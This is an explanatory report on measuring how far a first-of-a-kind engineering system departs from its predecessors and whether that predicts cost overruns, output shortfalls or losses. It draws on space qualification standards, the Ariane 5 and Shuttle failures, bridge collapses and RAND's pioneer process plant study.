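# Novelty relative to predecessors as a predictor of failure in first-of-a-kind engineering

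## What counts as new, what counts as failure, and what a prediction must show

First-of-a-kind engineering is the design and construction of systems with at least one essential part, process or operating condition that no earlier working system had. Examples include the first jet airliner and the first commercial nuclear power station. Engineers have long suspected that such systems go wrong more often than repeats of proven ones. Researchers have tried to predict how much trouble a design will have, before anyone has operated it, by measuring how far it departs from earlier designs. They have tried this for chemical plants, weapons, rockets, spacecraft and reactors. Researchers do not yet know whether a similar method could work for frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

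A novelty measure is a rule that assigns a number or rank to how far a system departs from its predecessors, before the system operates. Such measures are hard to judge because people use "new" and "failure" loosely. A "new" pump may be unlike any made before or may only come from a different supplier, and a "failed" project may have exploded or opened a year late.

### Predecessors and degrees of newness

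A predecessor is an earlier system whose record people use to judge a new one. Which systems count depends partly on who has access to the record and where it came from. NETL's *Technology Learning Curve (FOAK to NOAK)* (2012), a costing guide from the US National Energy Technology Laboratory, counts power plants separately for each supplier. It treats one planned coal-gasification plant as the second of its kind, although rival vendors had already built several, because the rivals' experience was not available to this vendor in enough detail to help. Under ECSS (2018), a European standard for checking that space hardware meets its requirements, a supplier may sometimes skip testing a product by showing that it closely resembles one that has already qualified, but only if the earlier product did not itself qualify by resemblance. This condition prevents a long series of products, each qualified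 by its resemblance to the one before, from relying on a single old test.

Newness comes in degrees. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, imagine a firm that makes large electric ceiling fans, with the motor hidden and insulated against noise. A better blade would refine the same design, while a motor that works on a different principle would be a new part. A portable fan would use much the same blade, motor and controls in a new arrangement. The motor would sit in the room beside the blade, its size would affect how much air the fan could move, and the blade's performance would interact with the weight of the housing. The parts' good records in ceiling fans don't cover this arrangement, so a blade that ran smoothly for years may shake a light portable fan off a table.

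Henderson and Clark distinguish new parts from new arrangements of old parts, and call the difference a matter of degree. They drew this distinction to explain why established firms lose markets, but it is also useful for explaining why machines break.

The firm could also hang the same ceiling fan, unchanged, in a steam laundry. Safety bodies tend to count this as new. Havtil, which regulates Norway's offshore industry, includes known products in new uses under "new technology". DNV's *Qualification of New Technology* (2011), a guide to testing equipment whose failure would be dangerous or expensive, also counts proven technology in a new environment as new, and says that a novel assembly of proven parts may count too.

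Or the firm could send its drawings to a different factory, which would make the fan new only to its builder. *Classifications of Innovations Survey and Future Directions* (2017) separates studies of what is new to the world or the market from studies of what is new to the firm or its customers. Only novelty to the world makes a system a first of a kind, but a builder's inexperience can cause a familiar design to fail, so anyone measuring novelty has to state which kind they mean.

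The rules now in use disagree about how these cases rank. ECSS has four categories:

- A product that comes unmodified from the same manufacturer, after tests at least as severe as the new job requires, needs no further qualification.
- An unmodified product whose earlier tests were milder or different needs some extra qualification.
- A modified product needs extra or full qualification, and a change of manufacturer alone counts as a modification.
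- A newly designed product needs the full programme.

That ranking puts the fan in the laundry closer to its predecessor than the fan from the new factory. *The Habitable Worlds Observatory Technology Development Plan* (2026), written for a future space telescope, uses tests from a NASA guide that reverse this order. A technology is new if its application is novel, or if the application demands more performance, a more ambitious form or fit, or more integration than anyone has demonstrated. Only the laundry fan would be new under these tests, because they don't consider who the manufacturer is. The plan acknowledges that the range from new technology to heritage (the reuse of hardware, software or designs that have already worked in service) is continuous, and that placing a technology on it always takes some judgement.

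A novelty score is meaningful only once its user has named the comparison. *Large Language Model Consensus and Corpus-Adaptive Topic Modeling* (2026) makes the same point about patents, where a label of "radical" or "incremental" needs a stated frame of comparison and does not measure an invention's eventual influence.

### Three outcomes that people call failure

Failure here means loss of the system or mission, output below design, or cost and time above estimate. A fan, for example, could catch fire, move half the air promised on the box, or work perfectly but reach the shops a year late at twice the budget.

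Each outcome needs a standard set in advance. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, define a performance shortfall as a plant's failure to make product of acceptable quality in the quantities its design assumed. They exclude low output caused by a lack of customers or raw material. Their measure of cost growth compares estimated with actual capital cost after removing the effects of inflation, strikes, unusually bad weather and the owner's decisions to change the plant's size or products. It rightly includes design changes that the plant needed in order to work, because such late discoveries are the main way novelty would raise costs.

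A high cost is also different from an overrun. The first plant of a new type may be very expensive and still come in on budget if the estimators expected the expense. An overrun depends on the estimate as much as on the plant, so a more pessimistic estimate can eliminate it without any change to the plant.

This is one reason why a measure that predicts one outcome may not predict another. A second is that builders can trade one outcome for another. Suppose the fan's designers spend an extra year on the test bench and discover that the motor overheats. The fan is then late, but it doesn't catch fire. If designers test this carefully mainly when a product is very novel, novelty will be correlated with overruns but only weakly with losses, even though it was the source of the danger. A third reason is that the outcomes have different causes. A single bad seal can destroy an otherwise flawless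 rocket, whereas a chemical plant may make only 60 percent of its intended output because of a dozen small problems, none of them dangerous. Merrow and colleagues found that even within the same group of plants, cost growth and output had partly different predictors.

### Counting, rating and repetition

Most novelty measures belong to one of three families. The simplest is a count of new elements. For a chemical plant, these might be the process steps that nobody has used before at commercial scale; for the fan, they might be the parts and links between parts that differ from the last model. Two people with the same drawings should get roughly the same count, which is a great advantage. But a count gives a new switch the same weight as a new motor. It also depends on how finely the counter divides the machine, since a motor with a built-in speed controller could be one new element or two.

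Rating scales are meant to measure how far a system departs from its predecessors, as well as how many of its elements are new. An expert or a panel rates the system on a scale from "same as before" to "unlike anything before". The ECSS categories are a short scale of this type. The best-known longer one is the technology readiness level, which the US Government Accountability Office's *Technology Readiness Levels* describes as a scale from 1 to 9. Preliminary research on a basic concept is at 1, laboratory demonstration at about 4, and successful operation in the intended environment at 9. The scale rates how far a technology has been proven, which is closely related to its distance from a predecessor but not a direct measure of it. For example, a part at level 9 in its old use may deserve a lower rating in a new one.

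Ratings can capture things that a count misses, but they also reflect the raters' hopes. GAO's *TRA Guide*, a manual for assessing technology readiness, warns that optimism is pervasive in government acquisition programmes. It also warns that officials sometimes overlook a familiar technology when they reuse it in a different form or environment, which leads to overruns, delays or poor performance. Averages of ratings are also somewhat suspect, because the levels of a rating scale are in order but nobody has shown that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 7 to 8.

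The remaining family of measures counts how often anyone has done the thing before, regardless of the design. For rockets, the natural count is the number of earlier launches. For power plants, it is the plant's place in the series, which NETL uses in a cost formula. If the first plant costs A, the Xth costs A × X^(−b), where b depends on how much each doubling of the number of plants saves. At a saving of 6 percent per doubling, the NETL guide's typical value for experimental technology, b is about 0.089 and the fifth plant costs about 87 percent as much as the first. Many people also start to call a plant "Nth of a kind", or mature, at the fifth, a threshold the guide describes as somewhat arbitrary.

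Counting repetitions still depends on the rater's judgement when the design changes, even though it looks like the most objective method. NETL advises that a large, new and critical subsystem makes even a mature plant a first of a kind again, but the rater has to decide what counts as large.

A novelty measure of any family has to be complete before the system operates. Costs sometimes rise over the first few plants as operators discover that they need more components or more expensive ones. NETL's guide suggests that the plant where costs peak may then have to count as the first of its kind, and adds that nobody can know beforehand when this will happen. That convention may be sensible for drawing a cost curve, but it couldn't be used to test whether first plants cost more, because choosing the first plant by its observed cost would make the answer true by definition.

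### What a prediction has to show

A small invented example will illustrate the statistics. A firm has developed eight fan models. For each model, somebody counted the new elements before production began, and the accounts later showed how far the development cost exceeded the estimate. The table also records whether managers imposed a tight schedule and whether the firm had to recall the model as a fire risk.

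| Model | New elements | Cost above estimate | Tight schedule | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0% | No | Yes |
| B | 0 | 10% | No | No |
| C | 1 | 5% | No | No |
| D | 1 | 25% | Yes | No |
| E | 2 | 10% | No | No |
| F | 2 | 30% | Yes | No |
| G | 3 | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| H | 3 | 40% | Yes | No |

If an overrun above 15 percent counts as a failure, four of the eight models failed. The base rate, the share of past cases in a class that failed, is therefore 50 percent. That rate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases chosen as comparable. For a planned fan with two new elements, the firm could use all eight models and expect a 50 percent chance of failure, or use only the four models with two or more new elements, three of which failed, and expect 75 percent. The narrower class resembles the new fan more closely, but it has only four members, so one different result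 would move the rate by 25 percentage points.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It ranges from −1, when all the points lie on a falling line, through 0, when there is no linear trend, to 1, when they all lie on a rising line. In the table, the correlation between the number of new elements and overrun is 0.70. The best-fitting line predicts an overrun of 5.5 percent for a fan with nothing new, plus 8 percentage points for each new element.

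R-squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that a formula accounts for. Here, the squared differences between each model's overrun and the average overrun, 17.5 percent, add up to 1,300. The squared differences from the fitted line add up to 660, which is 49 percent less, so R-squared is 0.49. About half the variation remains. For example, two models each had two new elements, but one overran by 10 percent and the other by 30 percent.

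The number of new elements does not predict recalls among these eight models. The two recalled models averaged 1.5 new elements, as did the other six, so the correlation is zero. With only two recalls, this is weak evidence that novelty is harmless, but it is a reason not to assume that a result about budgets also holds for fires.

Even the correlation with overruns may be misleading. Managers rushed four of the models, and these had more new elements than the others (2.25 on average, against 0.75) and far larger overruns (about 29 percent, against 6). Perhaps the firm attempts its boldest designs when a competitor is close behind, and the haste causes the overruns. Competitive pressure would then be a confounder, a third factor that drives both novelty and failure. The usual remedy is to compare rushed fans only with other rushed fans, and unrushed with unrushed. Within each group, each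 new element goes with about 2 extra percentage points of overrun, instead of 8 across all the fans. This doesn't quite settle the matter in favour of haste, because new elements can themselves take up time and make a schedule tight. In that case, the comparison has removed part of novelty's own effect. The table doesn't show when or why the schedules became tight, which someone would have to find out to choose between these explanations.

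The list may also be incomplete. If the firm had begun a ninth fan with four new elements and cancelled it after spending twice the budget, a list of finished products would leave it out. Including it as an overrun of 100 percent would more than double the slope of the line, from 8 points per new element to about 17. This selection bias can also run the other way. A firm that quietly drops its troubled routine projects will make novelty look worse than it is. Merrow and colleagues' sample, like most in this field, consists of plants that companies built.

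Overfitting is the easiest of these traps to fall into. If the formula also includes seven irrelevant facts about each fan, such as the colour of its box, ordinary regression will normally reproduce all eight overruns exactly. R-squared becomes 1, but the formula is useless for the next fan. To avoid this, the formula should be fitted on some cases and tested on others. A line fitted to models A to D alone misses their overruns by 7.5 points on average and those of E to H by 10. Ignoring novelty and guessing that every later fan would overrun by the average of the first four would miss E to H by 15. The improvement from 15 to 10 is better evidence that the count predicts overruns than the R-squared of 0.49, although it rests on only four fans.

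## How newness leads to failure

In the fan example, the number of new elements correlated with overruns, but the table did not show why. Such a correlation is easier to trust when someone can trace how newness leads to failure. Engineers have identified several ways this happens, and a novelty measure that detects one can miss another completely.

### Hidden defects

A new design nearly always contains mistakes that its designers haven't noticed. Suppose a new rocket has ten hidden defects, and each has a 5 percent chance of causing a failure on any given flight, independently of the others. The chance that none of them causes a failure is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so the rocket fails about 40 percent of the time. If engineers find and remove five of the defects, the chance of failure falls to 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent. Reliability growth is the engineering term for this fall in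 the failure rate as people find defects in use and remove them.

In the model, the chance of failure rises with the number of new elements, because a modified design keeps the repaired parts of its predecessor and gains new defects only where it has changed. If each new element adds one defect with a 5 percent chance of causing failure, a design with one new element fails 5 percent of the time, one with five fails 23 percent of the time, and one with ten fails 40 percent of the time.

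Real defects vary in how likely they are to cause failure. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of how the US military tests its equipment, explains that early testing brings the largest gains because the likeliest failures tend to show up first. A defect with a 20 percent chance of causing failure in each use has an 89 percent chance of causing at least one in ten uses, while a defect with a 1 percent chance has only about a 10 percent chance. Ten successful flights are therefore decent evidence that a rocket has no defects that often cause failure, but very poor evidence that it is free of those that rarely do.

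The same review describes a formula that came from test records for aircraft accessories in the 1960s. The expected number of failures by time T is μT^β, where μ sets the scale and a β below 1 means that failures are becoming rarer. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, lists about 16 serious failures of the Shuttle's main engines in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half of that time and three in the second. Those counts imply a β of about 0.3, so each doubling of running time cuts the failure rate by about 38 percent. They illustrate the formula but don't test it, since some value of β will fit any two counts.

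Reliability growth also requires someone to act on the problems that failures expose. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's latest risk model to reconstruct the Shuttle's risk at successive points in its thirty years of flight. The risk barely improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main sources, and it fell substantially only after major events such as the losses of Challenger and Columbia. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the booster seals on earlier flights before a seal failure destroyed Challenger. According to Feynman, officials took the survival of those flights as evidence that the erosion was acceptable.

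Small changes can also put new defects into an old system. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank, more debris struck the spacecraft, and the reconstructed risk of losing the crew rose by about 80 percent, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a NASA-funded study by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett. The Shuttle had flown more than 80 times by then, so anyone judging its novelty by the number of previous flights would have considered it thoroughly familiar.

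### Old parts in new conditions

Removing defects makes a system more reliable only under the conditions that exposed them. In an example from the National Research Council, engineers test a system in the cold and fix what breaks. If they next test it in the heat, it may do worse than it did in the cold, even though it now has fewer defects.

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course less than 40 seconds into its flight, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit's design, especially its software, was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4.

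One routine in the software aligned the unit's sensors on the launch pad. It served no purpose after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that controllers could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need this feature. The developers kept it anyway, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

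The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and stored it in a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number could not get that high. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, so the number exceeded the limit and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then treated the unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

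A count of new parts would have given this software a score of zero. The European qualification rules described earlier would do better, because they call for extra tests when conditions change, but somebody has to notice the change. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. In 1992 they also decided to simulate the whole flight with a software model of the unit instead of the real one, partly because they regarded the real one as already qualified. The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

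A novelty measure could count changed conditions as well as changed parts, but a new rocket changes the conditions for almost everything on board, and most of these changes are harmless. The developers identified seven variables that might exceed their limits and protected four of them. They did not protect the other three, including the one that caused the failure, because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin made it unnecessary. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that they had checked this belief against any trajectory.

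### Beyond the tested range

A design can also move away from its predecessors gradually, without a new part or an obviously new setting. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which opened in July 1940, had a main span of 2,800 feet, well short of the Golden Gate Bridge's 4,200, but its deck was extremely slender. The span was 72 times the deck's width, against about 47 times for the Golden Gate, and the girders that stiffened the deck were only 8 feet deep. The designers had allowed for the steady sideways push of winds much stronger than any the bridge met. In November 1940 a wind of about 42 miles per hour set the deck twisting. The twisting changed the flow of air around the deck, which made the twisting worse until the deck tore apart.

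Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker, in *Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (1977), grouped Tacoma Narrows with the collapses of the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay Bridge in 1879 and the Quebec Bridge in 1907. They argued that these disasters followed the same pattern. After a type of bridge succeeds, engineers make later examples longer, lighter or cheaper, until an effect that earlier designers could safely ignore, such as the wind's action on a flexible deck, becomes strong enough to destroy the bridge. The engineers may have correctly followed accepted rules that no longer covered the structure.

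If the series also includes the box-girder bridges that collapsed in Wales and Australia in 1970, the gaps between disasters are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. Some engineers therefore suspect a thirty-year cycle, perhaps because the people who remember a design's original assumptions take that long to retire.

Four gaps are very few, and their regularity is less striking when other collapses are counted. If such disasters struck at random, about once every 31 years, the chance that all four gaps would fall between 28 and 33 years would be roughly 1 in 75,000. But this calculation treats the five dates as the only candidates, and there were many other notable collapses, including Angers in 1850, Ashtabula in 1876, Quebec again in 1916 and the Silver Bridge in 1967. Suppose a notable collapse happens at random every five years on average. After any one of them, there is a 70 percent chance that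 at least one more will occur between 27 and 33 years later. The chance of linking four such steps in a row is about 24 percent, and higher for someone who can also choose where to start.

According to the cycle, another failure was due in about 2000. In June of that year, London's new Millennium Bridge, a very shallow suspension footbridge, swayed so much under its first crowds that its operators closed it. This fits Sibly and Walker's mechanism well, since walkers had reinforced a sideways motion that the design rules didn't cover. However, the earlier bridges in the cycle collapsed, so the Millennium Bridge belongs with them only if swaying counts as the same kind of failure.

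The series also leaves out the bridges that went far beyond their predecessors and survived. The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record span in 1931 and is still in use. Without a list of all such bridges, nobody can calculate how often extrapolation ends in collapse. The case for the mechanism is much better than the case for the cycle, but it is still hard to turn into a measure of novelty. Tacoma Narrows was shorter than the Golden Gate, so a measure based on length would have missed what was unusual about it, which was its slenderness. Wind had wrecked several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, but choosing slenderness in advance would have required someone to suspect that wind could also shake a modern bridge to pieces.

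### Failure modes missing from the risk analysis

A probabilistic risk assessment estimates a system's chance of failure by adding up the known ways its parts can fail. Anything the analysts leave out or underrate makes the estimate too low, and a new system gives them the least experience to draw on. Benjamin and colleagues collected successive estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle crew on one flight:

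| Date of estimate | Basis | Chance per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | More use of failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house assessment, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar to 1995, unpublished | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full assessments after the loss of Columbia | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| In hindsight | Hamlin's reconstruction for the first flight, in 1981 | About 1 in 12 |

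The later estimates are for a safer vehicle, so only those of 1982 and 1983 are directly comparable with the last row. Feynman found an even wider range of estimates in 1986, from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

The reconstruction is itself a model, made by people who knew which parts had failed. In the version that collectSPACE reported in 2011, the risk was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which ended in the loss of Challenger. If those figures were right, NASA had a 7 percent chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. NASA may have been lucky, or the reconstruction may somewhat overstate the risk. The managers' figure was much further off, since it implied about a 1 in 4,000 chance of losing a Shuttle in 25 flights.

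The best early estimate relied more on the record of other rockets. Feynman describes a similar calculation by a range safety officer, who found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, about 1 in 25. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew, whereas the Shuttle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". In this case a crude base rate was more accurate than the judgement of people who knew the Shuttle well.

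The models left out some dangers altogether, such as errors in the Shuttle's flight software. Orr (2015), who analysed these errors, recounts that the work eventually led NASA to add them to its risk assessment. But Benjamin and colleagues class the causes of both fatal accidents as underappreciated rather than unknown. NASA knew before Challenger that the seals could fail in the cold, and before Columbia that foam could damage the spacecraft, but it greatly underestimated the probabilities.

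Benjamin and colleagues therefore propose an allowance for unknown and underappreciated risks, in guidelines drawn largely from NASA's system safety handbook. They estimate that just before the Challenger accident, the Shuttle's true risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have calculated. The hidden risk was thus about four times the calculated risk, a ratio they consider typical of complex systems with little or no operating experience. If an agency will accept a 1 in 100 chance of losing a new vehicle, a ratio of 4 means the calculated risk must be no more than 1 in 500. The ratio falls to zero once a system has been used at least 125 times and its failure rate has levelled off.

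### Rival explanations

The ratios proposed for new systems also suggest that time pressure matters more than novelty. Benjamin and colleagues suggest a ratio of about 1 for a system like the American Delta rocket, 2 for Atlas, 4 for the Shuttle and up to 9 for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family. They describe the time pressure on these programmes as mild, moderate, significant and extreme, respectively. Newness doesn't explain this order, because the Shuttle has twice the ratio of Atlas even though Atlas was a largely new design and they call the Shuttle's technology "fairly mature". With only four programmes, and descriptions written after the failures, this is far from proof that time pressure matters more, but it does mean that these data can't show that novelty does.

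Schedule pressure could plausibly lead to failure by making human error more likely. Benjamin and colleagues cite a method for predicting human error in which a constant shortage of time makes mistakes five times as likely. In the same method, poor training has an equally large effect on how people interpret a situation and plan a response, which is a reason to suspect that a team's inexperience also contributes to failure. Tight budgets can contribute too, by reducing testing. *Low NASA Budgets Threaten Spaceflight Safety*, a news report on the 2015 findings of NASA's safety panel, notes that the panel repeatedly raised the need for enough money and time to test new vehicles.

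Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, go further and attribute most failures to people. In the 54 failures and other serious incidents they reviewed, mostly involving rockets and spacecraft, human errors far outweighed faulty hardware as root causes. They deliberately left reused hardware off their list of causes because, in their view, the real cause is human failure, such as not testing the hardware properly or not checking its unstated limits. Ariane 5 fits this description, but it is also a clear case of harm from new conditions, because the developers' mistake would have done no damage if they had flown the same software on another Ariane 4.

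The defect-removal model can fit both kinds of explanation. Newness affects how many defects a design starts with, while time, money and skill affect how many of them the builders remove before the first flight. Suppose each defect has a 5 percent chance of causing failure. A rocket that starts with ten defects and has five removed in testing has the same 23 percent chance of failure as one that starts with five and has none removed. Benjamin and colleagues similarly argue that heritage reduces hidden risks only where other factors, such as testing and management, are poor.

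Individual accidents rarely help distinguish between these explanations. Boeing's Starliner, a new crewed spacecraft, lost five thrusters during a mission and was briefly out of control. According to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, NASA's safety panel found that the programme had not fully validated the system before launch and had no proper ground simulator for testing hardware and software together. Because Starliner was both new and undertested, its problems are consistent with either explanation.

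Cases where the explanations predict different results would provide better evidence. If inexperience is the main cause, a veteran builder's new design should do nearly as well as its old one, and a novice's copy of a proven design should do badly. To test for haste or lack of money, researchers would need each project's original schedule and budget, because the new design could affect later versions.

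## Process plants: counting the steps that are new

Researchers need comparable records from many projects to separate the effects of novelty from those of haste or inexperience. Process plants, which turn raw materials into products such as fuels, plastics and metals, have provided one of the more detailed sets of such records. In the late 1970s the US government hoped to replace imported petroleum with synthetic fuels from coal and shale, but the plants' estimated costs kept rising. The Department of Energy hired the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to find out why.

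RAND began by reviewing earlier experience in *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979). The review found that innovation, design changes and vague plans were among the main sources of estimating error in every type of system it examined. Cost estimates had risen sharply for all ten energy plants in the review, and three of the four completed plants performed poorly.

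Ten plants were too few for statistical analysis, so the next stage, the Pioneer Plants Study, examined chemical, oil and mineral plants that resembled the planned fuel plants. Merrow and colleagues took their method from earlier weapons studies that had related cost overruns to measures of technical advance.

### How RAND gathered the data

Between September 1978 and April 1980, 34 firms gave RAND confidential records of plants they had built in the United States and Canada. These firms made well over half of US chemical sales. They sent data on 58 plants, but RAND dropped 14 because key facts were missing. The remaining 44 had cost $7.5 billion in 1980 dollars. RAND collected more than 400 items of information about each, and a typical firm spent six months and $10,000 per plant assembling them.

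The firms made the final choice of which plants to include. RAND asked them for medium-sized to large plants with some new technology, and told them not to choose a plant solely because its cost or output had differed from expectations. It also promised not to publish anything that might identify a plant. The study therefore has no graphs of individual plants, and outsiders can't refit its equations.

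RAND measured each plant's average production in months 7 to 12 after start-up as a percentage of its design output. The average for the 43 plants with available data was 72 percent. Companies usually assumed at least 85 percent in their financial plans, and 22 of the 43 plants fell short of that. Nearly a quarter produced less than half of their design output.

Shortfalls of this size can ruin a plant financially. In RAND's example, a $1.6 billion shale-oil plant running at 85 percent of its design capacity could earn a 15 percent return by selling oil at just under $40 a barrel. At 50 percent, it would have to charge more than $60 a barrel to earn the same return.

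For cost, RAND divided each estimate by the plant's final cost, so a ratio of 0.5 means the plant cost twice as much as the estimate. It had 106 usable estimates for 40 plants, made at various stages between early research and construction. RAND excluded inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and some other causes from its measure. Together these accounted for only about a quarter of the average underestimate, though many people in the industry blamed overruns on the first four.

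### Eight measures of novelty

RAND divided each plant into blocks, which are steps that change the material chemically or physically. One block may contain several large machines. A block was new if no commercial plant had used its technology before, even if the technology had worked in a pilot plant, which is a small version built for testing. The average plant had between five and six blocks, of which 1.7 were new.

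Another measure concerns heat and mass balances, the equations for the energy and material that enter and leave each step. Engineers need them to size each piece of equipment. Calculating the equations from theory is riskier than basing them on data from earlier commercial plants.

| Measure | Correlation with estimate ÷ final cost | Correlation with output |
|---|---|---|
| Share of capital cost in new technology | −0.53 | −0.33 |
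| Number of new steps | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| New steps as a share of all steps | −0.35 | −0.51 |
| Number of new combinations of proven steps | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| Share of heat and mass balances known from earlier plants | +0.28 | +0.76 |
| Any equipment new to commercial use | −0.18 | −0.45 |
| First commercial use in the US or Canada | −0.30 | −0.53 |
| First use by the company | −0.17 | −0.34 |

All eight correlations have the expected sign for both outcomes. The sign is positive for the share of known balances because a high share indicates familiarity. But the measure that best predicts cost is one of the weakest predictors of output.

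The share of capital in new technology probably predicts cost well because overruns are measured in money. A new reactor that costs twice as much as expected adds 50% to the plant's cost if it was half the budget, but only 5% if it was a twentieth. The price of a faulty step hardly matters for output, because the steps in these plants are linked in a continuous line. A cheap filter that clogs can stop production as completely as an expensive reactor that cracks.

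The continuous line also explains why the number of new steps predicts output better than their share of all steps. Suppose each new step is down 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, and the proven steps never fail. A plant with three new steps runs 0.9^3, or about 73 percent, of the time, whether it has five proven steps or fifteen. RAND's data roughly fit this model, because the total number of steps did not help predict output once the analysts knew how many were new.

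Merrow and colleagues were surprised by how strong a predictor the balances were. They had expected this measure to overlap with the number of new steps, but the two were only weakly related. They suspected that the balances reflect where in the line the new steps are. If the last of ten steps is new, engineers can take nearly all the balances from earlier plants, but if the first is new, they have to guess what will flow into the other nine.

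### Predicting output

RAND combined the best predictors in one equation:

Output (% of design) = 85.77 − 9.69N + 0.33B − 4.12W − 17.91S

- N is the number of new steps.
- B is the percentage of heat and mass balances known from earlier plants.
- W is how much difficulty engineers had with waste handling during development, from 0 to 5.
- S is 1 if the plant mainly processes or produces solids, and 0 otherwise.

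For a plant with three new steps, half its balances known, a waste rating of 2 and no solids, the equation gives about 65 percent of design output (85.77 − 29.07 + 16.5 − 8.24).

Each new step directly lowers output by almost 10 points, and often lowers it further by making the balance equations less reliable. Suppose a ten-step plant has the same number of balance equations for each step, all known, and its owner replaces one proven step with a new one. If the new step is the last, the plant loses about 10 points for the step itself and 3 for the balances. If it is the first, and none of the balances are reliable any longer, the plant loses about 43 points in total.

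The 15 plants that handled solids averaged 49 percent of design output, against 84 percent for the other 28. The solids term accounts for about 18 points of this 35-point gap. Another 14 come from the balances, because only 26 percent of those for the solids plants were known from earlier plants, compared with 69 percent for the others. Merrow and colleagues suspected that engineers understand the behaviour of solids much less well than that of liquids and gases, which makes it hard to apply experience from one plant to the next.

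The equation accounts for 90 percent of the variation in output (R-squared 0.90), and its estimates were within 10 percentage points of actual output for about three-quarters of the plants. It is most reliable near the middle of the data, because a straight-line formula has no upper or lower limit. For a plant with no new steps, every balance known, no waste difficulties and no solids, the estimate is 119 percent of design output. For a solids plant with six new steps, no known balances and the worst waste rating, it is −11 percent. Some plants do exceed their design output, because designers make equipment slightly too large, but output cannot be negative.

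### Predicting cost

The cost equation has more terms:

Estimate ÷ final cost = 1.12196 − 0.00297P − 0.02125I − 0.01137C + 0.00111D − kU

- P is the percentage of the estimated cost in technology new to commercial use.
- I is how much difficulty engineers had with impurities during development, from 0 to 5.
- C is the number of steps in the plant.
- D is the percentage of three items that the estimate included: land, initial stocks and staff costs before opening.
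- U is how poorly defined the project was, from 2 (engineering complete, site thoroughly studied) to 8 (neither begun).
- k is 0.04011 if the process was ready for commercial or near-commercial use, and 0.06361 if it was still in research and development.

The two values of k are alternatives. RAND fitted a general penalty for poor definition (0.04011) and an extra one for processes still in development. The value 0.06361 is already the sum of the two, so adding 0.04011 to it would count the general penalty twice.

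Suppose engineers estimate $100 million for a six-step plant with 30 percent of its cost in new technology, an impurity rating of 2 and one of the three items included. If the process is still in development and U is 6, the ratio is 0.58 and the plant should cost about $173 million. If the engineers make the same estimate later, when the process is ready and U has fallen to 3, the ratio is 0.84 and the expected cost is $119 million. If the plant in the later estimate had no new technology but was otherwise the same, the expected cost would be $108 million.

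Much of the apparent effect of novelty therefore comes from estimating too early. For a process that is past development, the share of new technology and the state of the plans matter about equally. A difference of one standard deviation in either changes the ratio by about 0.07. Poorly defined plans also do more harm when the process itself is still in development.

This equation accounts for 83 percent of the variation, and its results were within 15 percentage points of the true ratio for 94 percent of the estimates. The choice of impurities is slightly puzzling. Merrow and colleagues singled out impurities and corrosion as the development problems most closely related to cost, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.36, but they also list a correlation of −0.67 for difficulties with process pressures. That figure may be a misprint, since it would be stronger than the correlation for any of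 the eight novelty measures.

### How far to trust the equations

RAND fitted both equations to the same plants it used to choose the variables, and kept none aside for testing. The analysts picked four predictors of output from the 26 candidates listed in the study. By a rough calculation, choosing the best of 26 irrelevant, unrelated variables at each of four stages would typically produce an R-squared of about 0.4 with 43 plants, or about 0.6 if the analysts had searched all 400 items. An R-squared of 0.90 is too high to be an accident of this kind, but the equation would almost certainly do worse on new plants. The analysts had also predicted the importance of new technology before they saw the data, which counts in RAND's favour.

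The cost equation is based on 106 estimates from only 40 plants, and estimates for the same plant rest on mostly the same facts. The study's significance tests treat all 106 as independent. With 40 independent cases, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.31 to pass the usual test, and only the first three novelty measures in the table would pass it for cost.

Hindsight is another problem. On average, the firms had completed their plants almost seven years before the engineers rated the difficulties with waste and impurities, so the engineers usually knew how the plants had turned out. An engineer whose plant had failed might well remember its development as harder than it seemed at the time. RAND later found that engineers rating unfinished projects rarely disagreed by more than one point, which suggests that the ratings are consistent but doesn't rule out hindsight bias. The number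 of new steps is less vulnerable to hindsight, because anyone with a diagram of the plant can count them before construction.

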